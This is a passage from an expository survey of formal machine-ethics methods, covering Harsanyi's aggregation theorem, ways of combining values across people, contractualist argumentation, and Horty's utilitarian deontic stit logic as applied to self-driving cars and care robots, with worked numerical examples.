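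An agent that looks only at the worst-off person must therefore break one of the assumptions. Let A′ be the mirror image of A, with utilities 1, 10 and 10. A coin toss between A and A′ gives the three people expected utilities of 5.5, 10 and 5.5, so everyone prefers it to a certain 5 each. If the agent looks at final outcomes, it chooses the certain 5 against everyone's interests, because the toss always leaves someone with 1. If it looks at expected utilities, it ranks the toss above both A and A′, but expected utility theory does not allow a lottery to be better than every outcome it could produce.

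Some critics would accept this second result, because a toss gives the first and third people an equal chance. Greaves cites the economist Peter Diamond among those who question whether the overall ranking should obey expected utility theory. The theorem shows what an agent gives up if it doesn't add up welfare across people, but it doesn't refute these critics.

### Weights and comparisons between people

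The theorem doesn't determine the weights. A ranks above B when 4*a*<sub>1</sub> + 4*a*<sub>2</sub> is greater than 5*a*<sub>3</sub>. If the first two people each have a weight of 1, B ranks above A whenever the third has a weight above 1.6. An agent could give the third person a weight of either 2 or 0.01 and still satisfy all of Harsanyi's assumptions.

Even with equal weights, the ranking of options can depend on the unit used to measure each person's utility, and a person's choices between lotteries do not fix that unit. Doubling all of someone's utilities leaves those choices unchanged. But if the designer doubles the third person's numbers, A gives 10 + 10 + 2 = 22 and B gives 6 + 6 + 12 = 24, so the agent switches from A to B. To choose between the two scales, the designer has to judge how a gain to the third person compares with a gain to the others, a judgment that philosophers and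 economists call an interpersonal comparison.

The worst-off rule also requires interpersonal comparisons, of both utility levels and units. If the designer adds 10 to all of the third person's utilities, the totals become 31 and 28, and A still leads by 3. But the lowest utility is now 10 under A and 6 under B, so the worst-off rule switches to A.

A common shortcut gives everyone's best option a score of 1 and their worst a score of 0, which assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake. With only two options, adding the scores is the same as taking a majority vote. The first two people each give A a 1, the third gives B a 1, and A wins by 2 to 1. A would still win if the third person stood to lose 500 from it instead of 5.

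### Whether the numbers measure welfare

Even if the utilities in Harsanyi's theorem are on comparable scales, they may not measure how well people's lives go. Suppose the numbers in the example measure welfare, but everyone dislikes risk, so each person's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is the square root of their welfare. Such a person would be indifferent between a guaranteed welfare of 4 and a coin toss between 0 and 16. The sum of these utilities is about 7.32 for A and 7.35 for B. An agent that followed Harsanyi's formula with equal weights would choose B, although A contains more welfare.

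*The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015) distinguishes two objections of this kind. The economist Amartya Sen argued that Harsanyi had no independent measure of welfare, so he had not shown that social welfare is the sum of individual welfare as classical utilitarians understand it. John Weymark argued that the sum depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers to represent the rankings. The axioms concern only the rankings, and other numbers can represent the same rankings without the social value equalling the sum of the individual values.

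Fleurbaey and Mongin reply by imagining a classical utilitarian who ranks risk-free outcomes by total welfare. They assume that this person can extend the ranking to lotteries while meeting Harsanyi's conditions. They prove that each individual's utility must then be a straight-line function of that individual's welfare, so the two measures differ only in their units and starting points. Anyone else who meets the conditions must use a weighted sum of the same welfare numbers. Fleurbaey and Mongin acknowledge that this does not establish equal weights.

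The reply depends on the assumption about lotteries, which fails in the square-root example. Everyone there prefers a guaranteed welfare of 5 to a coin toss that gives them all either 0 or 16. An agent that maximises expected total welfare would choose the toss, because each person's expected welfare is 8. The proof therefore works only against critics who agree that a utilitarian should never overrule a preference that everyone shares.

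Greaves argues instead that the dispute is about words. She suggests that "well-being" did not refer to one precise scale before decision theory existed, so Harsanyi was free to make it precise using choices under risk. This may mean that Harsanyi made no mistake, but a designer still has to choose a scale, and in the example that choice determines whether the agent picks A or B.

Utilities inferred from people's answers can also include their prejudices. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019) discusses the Moral Machine, a website that asked people whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident and collected over 30 million responses. Researchers used the data to infer how much utility people assign to saving, for example, a young person rather than an old one. If a culture assigned less value to members of a minority, the inferred utility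 of saving them would be lower. Adding up these utilities would measure which victims people prefer to save rather than how much welfare each choice preserves.

### When people disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem uses the same probabilities for everyone. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell showed in 2017 what changes when an agent serves several people who hold different beliefs. Suppose the agent wants a policy that nobody could replace with one that everyone considers at least as good and someone considers better, each judging by their own beliefs. It can find such a policy by maximising a weighted sum of the utilities that the people expect. Splitting that sum according to what the agent might observe gives

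$$\sum_i w_i E_i[u_i] = \sum_o \sum_i w_i P_i(o)\, E_i[u_i \mid o],$$

where *P<sub>i</sub>*(*o*) is the probability that person *i* gave to observation *o*. After observing *o*, the agent therefore acts as if person *i* had the weight *w<sub>i</sub>P<sub>i</sub>*(*o*). People whose beliefs predicted the observation well gain influence, and the others lose it.

Suppose the assistant will choose between A and B after looking at the weather. The weather doesn't affect how much anyone enjoys either outing. The first two people think the chance of rain is 20%, and the third thinks it is 80%. All three start with a weight of 1.

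| Weather | Weights after observation | Weighted total for A | Weighted total for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 | 16.2 | 10.8 | A |
| Rain | 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 | 4.8 | 7.2 | B |

The policy works like a bet on the weather. By their own beliefs, the three people expect 9.2, 9.2 and 5. A coin toss between A and B would give them 8, 8 and 3.5, so all three prefer the policy. But if the chance of rain is really 20%, the third person can expect only 2, which is worse than the toss.

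The weights also multiply with each independent observation. After two dry days, each of the first two people counts 16 times as much as the third. This conflicts with utilitarian impartiality, because being wrong about the weather does not make someone's welfare less important. Greaves reports a related argument by Mongin and the economist Claude d'Aspremont that an observer should defer to people's tastes but not to their beliefs about facts.

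An agent can avoid the shift by keeping equal weights and using its own probabilities, but it will then sometimes reject a policy that everyone prefers. If the agent puts the chance of rain at 60%, it expects a total of 19.2 from the weather policy and 19.5 from the coin toss. It therefore prefers the toss, even though all three people prefer the weather policy.

### Combining value systems

People may also disagree about values. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, propose a way to combine their views into a consensus. Each person's value system contains scores from −1 to 1 for how well performing or not performing each action accords with each value, and numbers from 0 to 1 for how strongly the person prefers one value to another. The method combines the scores first and then the preferences. In both steps it looks for the consensus *c* that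 minimises

$$\left[\sum_i w_i\,|x_i - c|^p\right]^{1/p},$$

where *x<sub>i</sub>* is person *i*'s number and *w<sub>i</sub>* is that person's influence. Statisticians call this ℓ<sub>p</sub> regression. A larger *p* gives more importance to the people furthest from the consensus.

If three people with equal influence rate the importance of a value at 10, 10 and 1, the results are as follows:

| *p* | Consensus | Distances from the consensus | Total distance | Largest distance |
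|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 (the median) | 0, 0, 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 7 (the mean) | 3, 3, 6 | 12 | 6 |
| ∞ | 5.5 (midway between the extremes) | 4.5, 4.5, 4.5 | 13.5 | 4.5 |

Lera-Leri and colleagues call *p* = 1 utilitarian and *p* = ∞ egalitarian. The first label is misleading because the method with *p* = 1 behaves more like a majority vote, ignoring how far the minority is from the consensus. If the third person's rating fell from 1 to −1,000, the median would still be 10, but a loss that large would easily change the choice between A and B in a utilitarian sum. The distance between someone's opinion and the consensus also doesn't measure how much their life suffers.

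*Aggregating value systems for decision support* (Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to survey data from 34 European countries. The table shows the strength of the consensus preference for religiosity over permissiveness, where 0.5 means indifference.

| *p* | Countries have equal influence | Influence depends on population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 |
| 2 | 0.535 | 0.495 |
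| 3 | 0.548 | 0.521 |
| ∞ | 0.580 | 0.580 |

When influence depends on population, the preferred value changes between *p* = 2 and *p* = 3. At *p* = ∞, population makes no difference because the consensus lies halfway between the two most extreme countries, whatever the other 32 score. Georgia scores 0.94, which means that the country at the other extreme scores 0.22.

The two extremes can also produce a consensus with almost no content. In a second study, Lera-Leri and colleagues used the answers of 795 residents of a Dutch municipality about six energy policies and five values. With *p* = 1, the consensus was that no policy promoted any value, because no link between a policy and a value had majority support. With *p* = ∞, every policy promoted every value to degree 0.5, and all five values tied. The ordinary average, *p* = 2, kept more information, such as the fact that 45% of residents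 connected one of the policies with a particular value.

Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso (2025), in *Finding Our Moral Values*, suggest choosing *p* to suit the decision. They would use *p* = 1 when participation is high and representative, and *p* = ∞ for a decision like replacing stairs with ramps, which matters greatly to a small group. They acknowledge that a suitable value in between is hard to find. They warn that averaging opposed interpretations can produce one that nobody holds. They suggest treating "public security" and "personal security" as separate values if some people associate security with gun control and others with owning a gun.

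### Comparing reasons without adding them

In *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making*, Luis Marcos-Vidal, Giulio Antonio Abbo and Tony Belpaeme reject adding up welfare across people. They follow the philosopher Thomas Scanlon, who holds that an action is permissible if it can be justified by principles that no one could reasonably reject. On his account, a person must raise an objection on their own behalf, and anyone in a similar position must be able to raise it too. A loss of total welfare does not count as an objection because no individual can raise it on their own behalf.

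The framework uses ASPIC+, a system that builds arguments from premises and rules and then applies definitions like Dung's to decide which ones to accept. One argument can attack another's premise, contradict its conclusion, or show that one of its rules does not apply. An attack on a rule always succeeds, but an attack on a premise or conclusion fails if its target is stronger. The agent reaches a decision in three steps:

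1. It lists the possible moral reasons, each of which links a fact to one value for one person. It keeps a reason only if its strength reaches that person's threshold for the value.
2. It builds arguments for and against the action. Each argument normally contains one moral reason, together with undisputed facts that show why the person is entitled to raise it.
3. It gives each argument the strength of its moral reason and lets stronger arguments defeat weaker ones. The number of arguments on each side makes no difference.

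In the paper's example, a household assistant knows that one person has secretly smoked a cigarette and must decide whether to tell another, perhaps the smoker's partner. Everyone's threshold is 2.

| Value | Strength for the smoker | Strength for the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 3 | 1 |
| Autonomy | 2 | 2 |

The partner's privacy reason falls below the threshold, so the assistant drops it. The smoker's autonomy reason passes but supports no argument, because the rule about autonomy applies only to the person who would receive the information. This leaves two arguments. The smoker owns the information and finds it sensitive, which is a reason of strength 3 against telling the partner. The partner could use it to make better-informed choices, which is a reason of strength 2 in favour. The first is stronger, so the assistant keeps the secret. If the smoker had consented to disclosure,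 the rule behind the privacy argument would no longer apply, and the assistant would tell the partner.

This procedure does not require everyone to agree. The rule mentioned earlier, that a group accepts only the arguments every agent accepts, comes from a system that this framework builds on. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues reject that rule as too conservative. Their example is a self-driving car that must either hit a pedestrian or swerve and get scratched. The car's owner has a weak objection to swerving, so requiring unanimity might leave the car with no answer. When the agent compares the strengths of their reasons directly, the pedestrian's reason outweighs the owner's.

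The framework still depends on interpersonal comparisons. If the designer doubled the strength of all the partner's reasons, the autonomy reason would rise to 4 and the assistant would reveal the secret. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues acknowledge that people could manipulate the outcome by overstating their preferences, and that the link between an argument's strength and reasonable rejection remains informal.

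### The case for and against adding

In the three-person example, the contractualist agent chooses B if the strengths of the reasons match the losses and pass the thresholds, because the third person's complaint of 5 is stronger than the complaints of 4. This approach protects people from trade-offs like the earlier one between mild headaches and a life. If welfare were summed, gains of 0.01 to each of 501 people would outweigh the third person's loss of 5. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues cite research suggesting that people trust individuals and social robots that reason as contractualists more than those that reason as utilitarians. This research is relevant to whether people will accept such an agent, but it does not show that the agent's decisions are right.

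The same protection becomes hard to defend when the losses are similar in size. If 1,000 people would lose 4 each under B, the agent would still choose B to spare one person a loss of 5. In the smoking case, ten relatives with reasons of strength 2 would have no more influence than the partner alone.

The strongest-complaint rule can also lead an agent in circles. Consider three options:

| Option | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
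|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Z | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The agent prefers X to Y because the first person would lose 2 under Y, while the others would lose only 1 each under X. By the same reasoning, it prefers Y to Z and Z to X. The contractualist framework evaluates one action at a time, so an agent that could keep switching would move from Z to Y, from Y to X and from X back to Z, and would find each move justified. An agent that adds up welfare gets a total of 6 for each option, so it has no reason to switch.

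A designer can protect badly off people and still avoid these cycles by adding the square roots of welfare, a form of prioritarianism in which a unit counts for more when a person has less. In the three-person example, the total is 7.35 for B and 7.32 for A, so the agent chooses B. The number of people who gain still matters, and the agent would switch to A if a third person stood to gain 4 from it. But Harsanyi's theorem applies here too. Suppose that welfare and von Neumann–Morgenstern utility coincide, and that a coin toss would give everyone either 0 or 16. Everyone would prefer the toss to a certain 5, but an agent that adds the square roots of final outcomes would choose the certain 5 for them.

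## Deriving obligations from utility

Total welfare measures how good an outcome is, but the outcome of an agent's action often depends on what others do as well. In *Agency and Deontic Logic* (2001), the philosopher John Horty worked out what an agent ought to do in such situations. His theory, dominance act utilitarianism, is a deontic logic (a logic of obligation and permission) that assigns a value to every possible course of events and derives the agent's obligations from those values.

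Ordinary logics of necessity cannot represent obligation. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, point out that whatever is necessary is also true, whereas agents sometimes fail to do what they ought to do. A logic of obligation must therefore distinguish what an agent such as a car will do, what it can do, what it ensures, and what it ought to ensure.

### Histories, actions and guarantees

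Horty represents time as a tree of moments, each with one past and possibly several futures. A history is one complete path through the tree. An action at a moment *m* is the set of histories that remain possible once the agent performs it. Each history through *m* belongs to exactly one of the agent's actions. Horty also assumes that agents choose independently, so every combination of their actions is possible.

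An agent sees to it that *A* if *A* holds in every history that its action leaves open. Logicians write this as [α]*A*, where α is the agent, and call the theory stit logic, from "sees to it that". If braking always slows a car, a car that brakes sees to it that it slows down. But it does not see to it that a crash is avoided if that also depends on another driver reacting. A stricter, deliberative version also requires that *A* was not already inevitable, which excludes outcomes such as the sun rising.

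The theory then needs a number, Value(*h*), for each history *h*. To compare two actions *K* and *K*′, the agent considers each combination *S* of choices that the other agents could make:

$$K \preceq K' \iff \text{Value}(h) \le \text{Value}(h') \text{ for every } S,\ h \in K \cap S,\ h' \in K' \cap S.$$

*K*′ dominates *K* if this holds and the reverse does not. An action is optimal if no other action dominates it. The agent ought to see to it that *A*, written ⊙[α]*A*, if every optimal action guarantees *A*. It is permitted to see to it that *A* if it has no obligation to ensure the opposite.

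### Braking or swerving

Suppose a car is approaching an obstacle, and a car in the next lane may stay there or move over. Each choice by the two cars leads to a single history, with these values:

| Action | Other car stays | Other car moves |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | 6 | 4 |
| Swerve | 5 | 3 |
| Carry on | 1 | 1 |

Braking scores 1 higher than swerving whatever the other car does, and both score higher than carrying on. Braking is therefore the only optimal action, so the car ought to brake. This conclusion depends on comparing the actions column by column, because the worst result of braking (4) is lower than the best result of swerving (5).

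Now suppose swerving yields 5 if the other car stays and 9 if it moves. Braking is better in the first case and swerving in the second, so neither dominates the other, but both still dominate carrying on. The car has no obligation to brake and none to swerve, but it ought to avoid the obstacle, because both optimal actions guarantee that.

The result would be the same if the 9 were 9,000. Dominance uses only the order of the values, so any change that preserves the order does not change the obligations. The designer therefore does not need to measure how much better one history is than another, but a huge possible gain cannot outweigh a tiny possible loss.

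The definition also makes some things obligatory that people would not normally list. If the car ought to brake, and braking always jolts the passengers, then the car ought to see to it that they are jolted. It also ought to brake or hit a pedestrian, because any action that guarantees braking guarantees that the car brakes or hits a pedestrian. This is a version of Ross's paradox, in which an obligation to post a letter implies an obligation to post it or burn it. A car that hit the pedestrian would satisfy the weaker obligation while violating the stronger one, so an agent must check its action against all its obligations.

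With infinitely many actions, there may be no optimal one. *Utilitarian Deontic Logic and a Sequel* (Murakami, 2007) gives the example of an agent that can choose any whole number and obtains that much value. Under Horty's general definition, *A* is obligatory if every action that fails to guarantee *A* is dominated by an action that guarantees it, and every action at least as good as that dominating action also guarantees *A*. The agent therefore ought to choose a number above 2, but has no obligation to choose an even number. By the same reasoning, for every whole number *n*, it ought to choose a number above *n*, but no choice meets all these obligations.

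### Axioms that fit any utility

Murakami also summarises the axioms she had published for Horty's logic in 2004. They are complete, which means that they prove every formula that is true in all models of the theory, and the logic is decidable, so a mechanical procedure can always settle whether a formula is one of these. Van Berkel and Lyon (2019), in *A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic*, add time to the system. Their axioms include the following, where □*A* means that *A* is inevitable at this moment and ◇*A* that it is possible:

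- ⊙[α]*A* → ◇[α]*A*: if the agent ought to ensure *A*, it can.
- □*A* → ⊙[α]*A*: whatever is inevitable is trivially obligatory.
- ⊙[α](*A* → *B*) → (⊙[α]*A* → ⊙[α]*B*): obligations carry over to their logical consequences.

For example, a program can use these axioms to prove that a car ought to brake. Suppose the car ought to stop and, on this road, can stop only if it brakes, written □(stop → brake). By the second axiom, the car ought to see to it that it brakes if it stops. Since it ought to stop, it ought to brake by the third axiom.

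Utility does not appear in these axioms. Murakami found that any formula consistent with them is true in some finite model whose only values are 0 and 1, and that the same axioms hold if each agent has its own value function. Van Berkel and Lyon obtain the same valid formulas from models without values, in which certain choices count as ideal. An egoist and a utilitarian therefore reason by the same rules. Only the values in the model make an agent utilitarian, and the axioms cannot be used to check whether the designer chose those values well.

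### Robots that prove their actions permissible

In 2005 Konstantine Arkoudas, Selmer Bringsjord and Paul Bello encoded Horty's logic in Athena, a system that helps people construct proofs and checks each step. Their test case, as Murakami reports it, has two hospital robots. The first looks after a patient who is on life support but expected to recover gradually. The second looks after a patient in fair condition who suffers extreme pain and needs a costly drug. The researchers supplied a rating for each combination of actions:

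| First robot | Second robot | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Continues life support | Gives the drug | Best |
| Continues life support | Withholds the drug | Bad |
| Ends life support | Gives the drug | Very bad |
| Ends life support | Withholds the drug | Worst |

A "harsh utilitarian" code requires the first robot to end life support, and a common-sense code forbids the second robot from delaying the drug. Each code also has versions that govern both robots. Athena checked which codes imply the best outcome, assuming the robots meet their obligations. Only the common-sense code for both robots did.

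The name "harsh utilitarian" is misleading if the ratings represent total welfare. Continuing life support is better whatever the second robot does, and giving the drug is better whatever the first one does. Under Horty's definition, both common-sense duties would therefore follow from the ratings, without a separate code. Producing the ratings is the hard part of the case, and people did that before the proof began.

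*Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) generalizes the approach into a rule that a robot may perform only those actions it can prove permissible in a logic chosen by people. The paper argues that tests cannot establish trust as a proof can, because a robot can pass every test and still fail later. A proof rules out such failures only if the formal code and the description of the world are correct. If a hospital robot's description of the world omits the fact that a drug is out of date, the robot can prove that giving the drug is permissible.

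The rule also works only if the search for a proof ends. When a robot has not yet found a proof, the action may be forbidden or the search may just need more time, and the patient goes without the drug while the robot waits. Arkoudas's system did not guarantee that the search would stop. *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (Lyon and van Berkel, 2024) provides a procedure that always stops. It works backwards from the formula, checking for loops, and ends with either a proof or a countermodel, a concrete situation in which the formula is false.

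The procedure is used for three tasks. Duty checking determines whether an obligation follows from a set of known facts and duties, as in the proof about stopping and braking. Compliance checking tests whether a choice the agent is considering is consistent with its duties. Joint fulfilment checking determines whether the agent can still meet all its duties at once. In each case a person can inspect the proof or countermodel to see why the program returned that result.

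Lyon and van Berkel accept that logical methods may be too slow for decisions an agent must make quickly. They also cite a result that, even without obligations, deciding formulas about several agents is NEXPTIME-complete, which rules out an algorithm that is fast in every case.

### Obligations an agent cannot act on

An agent may be unable to tell which of its actions is optimal. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2019) describes three bets that Horty used to illustrate this. In each, someone places a coin heads up or tails up and hides it, and the agent can bet on heads, bet on tails or decline to bet. A correct bet wins €10 and an incorrect one wins nothing in all three, but the reward for declining differs.

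| Reward for declining | Objective obligation | Subjective obligation |
|---|---|---|
| €5 | Bet | None: it may bet or decline |
| €10 | None: it may bet or decline | Decline |
| €0 | Bet | Bet |

Horty's original definition gives the objective column. The coin already lies on the table, so only the side it shows is relevant. When declining pays €5, the best action is to bet on that side. The agent ought to bet whether the coin shows heads or tails, so it knows that it ought to bet, even though it could easily end up with nothing. When declining pays €10, a correct bet is equally good, so the agent has no obligation to take the certain €10. When declining pays nothing, the agent knows that it ought to win, but this knowledge is useless because it doesn't know which side to bet on.

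Ramírez Abarca and Broersen solve the puzzles by separating two kinds of obligation. An objective obligation depends on the actual situation, while a subjective obligation depends on every situation the agent cannot distinguish from the actual one. For subjective obligations, one action dominates another only if it does so across all of those situations. If declining pays €5, betting on heads yields €10 or €0, betting on tails yields €0 or €10, and declining yields €5 either way, so no action dominates another. If declining pays €10, it dominates both bets. If declining pays nothing, both bets dominate it, so the agent ought to bet but has no subjective obligation to win.

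This treats an unknown fact like another agent's simultaneous choice. If the other person placed the coin at the moment of the bet, Horty's original definition would already give the results in the last column. The agent knows equally little in both cases, so it is odd that the timing should change what the agent ought to do. This supports the case for a separate subjective notion.

Objective and subjective obligations also lead to different judgments of a mistake. A doctor who does not know how to stop a patient's bleeding fails to do what would objectively be best, but Ramírez Abarca and Broersen hold that we should excuse the doctor. Designers can use objective obligations to assess outcomes, but an agent needs subjective obligations to choose what to do.

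Horty preferred to solve the puzzles by adding types of action, as he and Pacuit do in *Action Types in Stit Semantics* (2017). "Bet on heads" is then the same type of action whichever way the coin lies, although its results differ. Broersen and Ramírez Abarca (2018), in *Formalising Oughts and Practical Knowledge without Resorting to Action Types*, reply that the puzzles do not require them. They object that nobody has found a finite set of axioms for a language with action types, whereas their own logic has one. But their logic assumes that an agent knows only what its own action guarantees, so a car can never know that another car is braking at the same moment.

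Subjective dominance also doesn't account for the size of a risk. Suppose a robot can give a patient a standard treatment (value 5) or one of two unlabelled bottles, one that will cure the patient (10) and one that will kill them (−1,000). No option dominates, so the theory permits the robot to pick either bottle, even one it is 99% sure is deadly. The theory needs probabilities to forbid this, and Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2021) later based obligations on beliefs and expected utility.

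### Rules of the road

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas apply Horty's logic to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a proposal from Intel's Mobileye division for how self-driving cars should behave. Its six rules, such as "do not hit someone from behind" and "right-of-way is given, not taken", are meant to prevent all accidents if every car follows them. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas formalise four of the rules and leave out the two on limited visibility and avoidable accidents, which they consider too vague.

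Even the rule against hitting someone from behind could mean either that the car has an obligation to ensure there is no such collision, or that it has an obligation not to deliberately ensure one. If a collision has become unavoidable, the first obligation lapses and the car satisfies the second trivially. In normal traffic, the first is often too strong, because no single action now can guarantee safety over a long period. The second is very weak, because a car complies even if it follows so closely that a crash is likely but not certain.

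The right-of-way rule leads to a stranger result. Let *p* mean that the car proceeds through a junction and *g* that the others have given it right-of-way. A natural reading is that the car ought to see to it that it does not proceed without right-of-way:

$$\odot[\alpha](\neg p \vee g).$$

Now suppose the car skids on a wet road and cannot avoid proceeding. Since *p* holds in every available history, an action can guarantee "¬*p* or *g*" only by guaranteeing *g*, so the car is now obligated to make everyone else give way.

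Shea-Blymyer and Abbas call this unreasonable and propose a rule they describe as more passive, under which the car ought to see to it that, always, if it has not been given right-of-way, it does not proceed. But "if not *g*, then not *p*" is logically equivalent to "not *p* or *g*", so the same derivation works for the new rule, and a skidding car again ought to make the others yield. A designer could avoid this by applying the rule only to a car that is still able to stop. The rule is also not enough on its own, because traffic stops at a junction where nobody takes right-of-way and nobody gives it. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore add an obligation on the whole group of cars to give right-of-way to one of them.

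Their most serious criticism concerns accidents between other cars. Under the proposal, a car is responsible only for potential accidents that involve itself. But a car that brakes repeatedly may lead the driver behind to do the same and cause a crash further back. If φ is a crash between two other cars, a car refrains from causing it when it deliberately sees to it that it does not deliberately see to it that φ. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas read the proposal as allowing a car to refrain from refraining, and in Horty's logic this is the same as causing the crash:

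$$[\alpha]_d \neg [\alpha]_d \neg [\alpha]_d\, \varphi \;\equiv\; [\alpha]_d\, \varphi,$$

where the subscript *d* marks the deliberative version. To see why, divide the car's actions into those that guarantee the crash and those that do not. If it has actions of both kinds, it refrains by choosing any action of the second kind. The only way not to refrain is to choose an action that guarantees the crash.

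The derivation is valid but covers fewer cases than the examples suggest. Repeated braking rarely guarantees a crash, because the drivers behind could still react in time. In this logic, a car that brakes repeatedly counts as refraining from causing a crash, even if it raises the chance of one from 1% to 60%. A rule against causing accidents between others would have to cover actions that raise the risk of an accident as well as those that guarantee one.

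### What the model checker found

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also wrote a program that determines whether a car's controller has a given obligation, which is different from checking that the car will meet it. The program represents the controller as a set of states connected by actions, with a weight on each transition. A rule combines the weights along a path into the value of a history, such as the shortest time to collision at any point on the path.

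For each action available at the start, the program calculates the best and worst values that could follow. It discards an action if its best value is below the worst value of some other action, and then checks whether every remaining action guarantees the formula. This is simpler than Horty's method because it does not compare actions separately for each choice the other agents could make. In the first braking example, the values range from 4 to 6 for braking and from 3 to 5 for swerving. These ranges overlap, so the program would keep both actions and fail to derive the obligation to brake.

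The researchers tested a published controller for entering and leaving a motorway. Its designer had shown that no collisions occur if every car uses it. The program confirmed that the car can enter the motorway, can reach an exit within four steps and has at least one future without a collision. But it found no obligation to avoid collisions, except in the state where the car has abandoned its attempt to enter. Whatever the car does, another could drive into it, so none of its actions guarantees safety, and an agent cannot be obliged to ensure what it cannot guarantee. The result was the same when the researchers checked only for an obligation to avoid a collision at the next step.

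They then changed the model so that the other car crashes only if it drives aggressively when the first car refuses to yield, and they gave yielding a high weight. When the first car passed an entry, yielding was now its only optimal action, and it had an obligation to avoid a collision at the next step. When they changed the weights to make refusing to yield optimal, this obligation disappeared and the car gained permission to drive aggressively.

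The weights also caused a problem for an ambulance that sometimes needs to leave the motorway early. The original model permitted it to do so. When the researchers made cautious cruising the optimal action in the modified model, the ambulance could lose that permission even with an exit within reach. The formal method makes the conflict visible, but the obligation to cruise depends on the weights, which include the patient's welfare only if the designer adds it.

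### One value for everyone

In the standard theory, each history has the same value for every agent. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2020) presents this as a simplifying assumption that all agents work towards a common goal. The theory can still be used when agents want different things, as drivers in traffic do, because dominance considers every choice the others could make instead of predicting what they will do. The shared value only has to represent how good each history is by the designer's chosen standard, such as total welfare.

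Agents with a common value can still fail to coordinate. Suppose two cars meet on a narrow road. If both keep left or both keep right, they pass safely, which has a value of 10. Otherwise they collide, which has a value of 0. The better side for each car depends on which side the other takes, so neither has an obligation to choose a particular side. Both can therefore meet all their obligations and still collide. As a group, the two cars ought to choose the same side, but this group obligation does not determine which side either should take.

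The theory can also describe altruists if the designer gives each agent its own value function. In the earlier gift example, an agent that values total welfare ought to keep what it has, while an agent that values only the other's payoff ought to give. If two agents of the second kind both give, they end up worse off than two egoists, and this outcome is consistent with the logic.

The theory also takes the values as given. Van Berkel and Lyon warn that moral problems are often hard to quantify, which was one reason for building models without utilities. Dominance requires only an order, so the designer can sometimes avoid exact numbers, for example by ranking every history with a crash below every history without one. But when histories benefit different people, ranking them by total welfare still requires the comparisons between people that Harsanyi's theorem leaves open.

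### After a suboptimal act

People usually think that a duty they have not yet carried out remains in force. If someone ought to visit a sick relative today or tomorrow and does not go today, it seems that they ought to go tomorrow. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas show that Horty's logic does not guarantee this. Suppose the histories have these values:

| Today | Tomorrow | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Visit | (No further choice) | 10 |
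| Stay at home | Visit | 4 |
| Stay at home | Work | 6 |

Today, visiting dominates staying at home, so the agent ought to ensure a visit today or tomorrow. If it stays at home today, its best remaining option is to work, so it is no longer obliged to visit. The obligation would remain if a visit tomorrow had a value of 8.

A utilitarian can accept this, because if the numbers include everything that matters to the relative, working really is better tomorrow. The objection is stronger when an agent escapes a promise by breaking it. The designer then has to include the promise's lasting importance in the values or add it as a separate norm.

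Shea-Blymyer and Abbas prove that some obligations persist if the agent acts optimally. For example, if the agent ought to ensure that φ holds at the next moment and takes an optimal action, then at the next moment it ought to ensure φ. This offers limited reassurance because the optimal action has already guaranteed φ, so the agent could not violate the obligation at the next moment. They also prove a version that applies after a suboptimal action, but only for models in which the best remaining actions are assumed to guarantee what the agent is still obligated to ensure.

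The demand for a guarantee also causes problems before anyone has acted wrongly. Suppose a visit tomorrow would be worth 10, a visit today 8 and no visit 0. Staying at home today leads to either 10 or 0, so neither staying at home nor visiting today dominates the other. Since staying at home does not guarantee a visit, the agent has no obligation today to visit at all, even though never visiting is the worst outcome. The obligation arises only tomorrow, when the agent has its last chance to visit.

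The choice of scale also affects what an agent owes after a wrong. Van Berkel and Lyon consider models in which each whole history has a value of either 0 or 1. If histories with the visit have a value of 1 and all others have 0, then once the agent has missed its last chance to visit, all the remaining histories have the same value, and it has no obligation that it could violate, not even to apologise. With values of 10 for a visit, 6 for an apology and 3 for neither, the agent ought to apologise after failing to visit. Two values are enough for Murakami's axioms, but an agent that should make amends needs a value function that gives different values to the histories that remain after it has done wrong.

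## Obligations when outcomes are uncertain

Dominance does not depend on how likely each case is. In the second braking example, neither action dominated the other. Braking was worth 6 if the other car stayed in its lane and 4 if it moved, while swerving was worth 5 and 9 in the same two cases. If the cases are equally likely, braking is worth (6 + 4)/2 = 5 on average and swerving is worth (5 + 9)/2 = 7. A car that maximises expected utility therefore ought to swerve.

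The obligation now depends on the size of the values as well as their order. If there is a 75% chance that the other car will stay, swerving has an expected value of 6 and braking 5.5. If the designer lowers the 9 to 6.5, the four values keep their order, but the expected value of swerving falls to about 5.4, so the car ought to brake.

Probabilities also settle the earlier case of the two unlabelled bottles, where dominance allowed a robot to pick one it was 99% sure would kill the patient. That bottle has an expected value of −989.9. Even the other bottle, which is 99% likely to be the cure, is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −0.1, so the robot ought to give the standard treatment, worth 5. If the designer had valued death at −300 instead of −1,000, the likely cure would be worth 6.9 and the robot ought to choose it.

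*From Actions to Obligations* (Cignarale, 2026) applies a logic of this kind to the Miners' Puzzle. Ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B. The rescuers don't know which, and they can block only one shaft against a flood. Blocking the right shaft saves everyone, blocking the wrong one kills everyone, and blocking neither kills one miner. If the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, blocking one saves 5 miners on average and blocking neither saves 9. The rescuers therefore ought to block neither, even though they know that blocking one of the shafts would save all ten.

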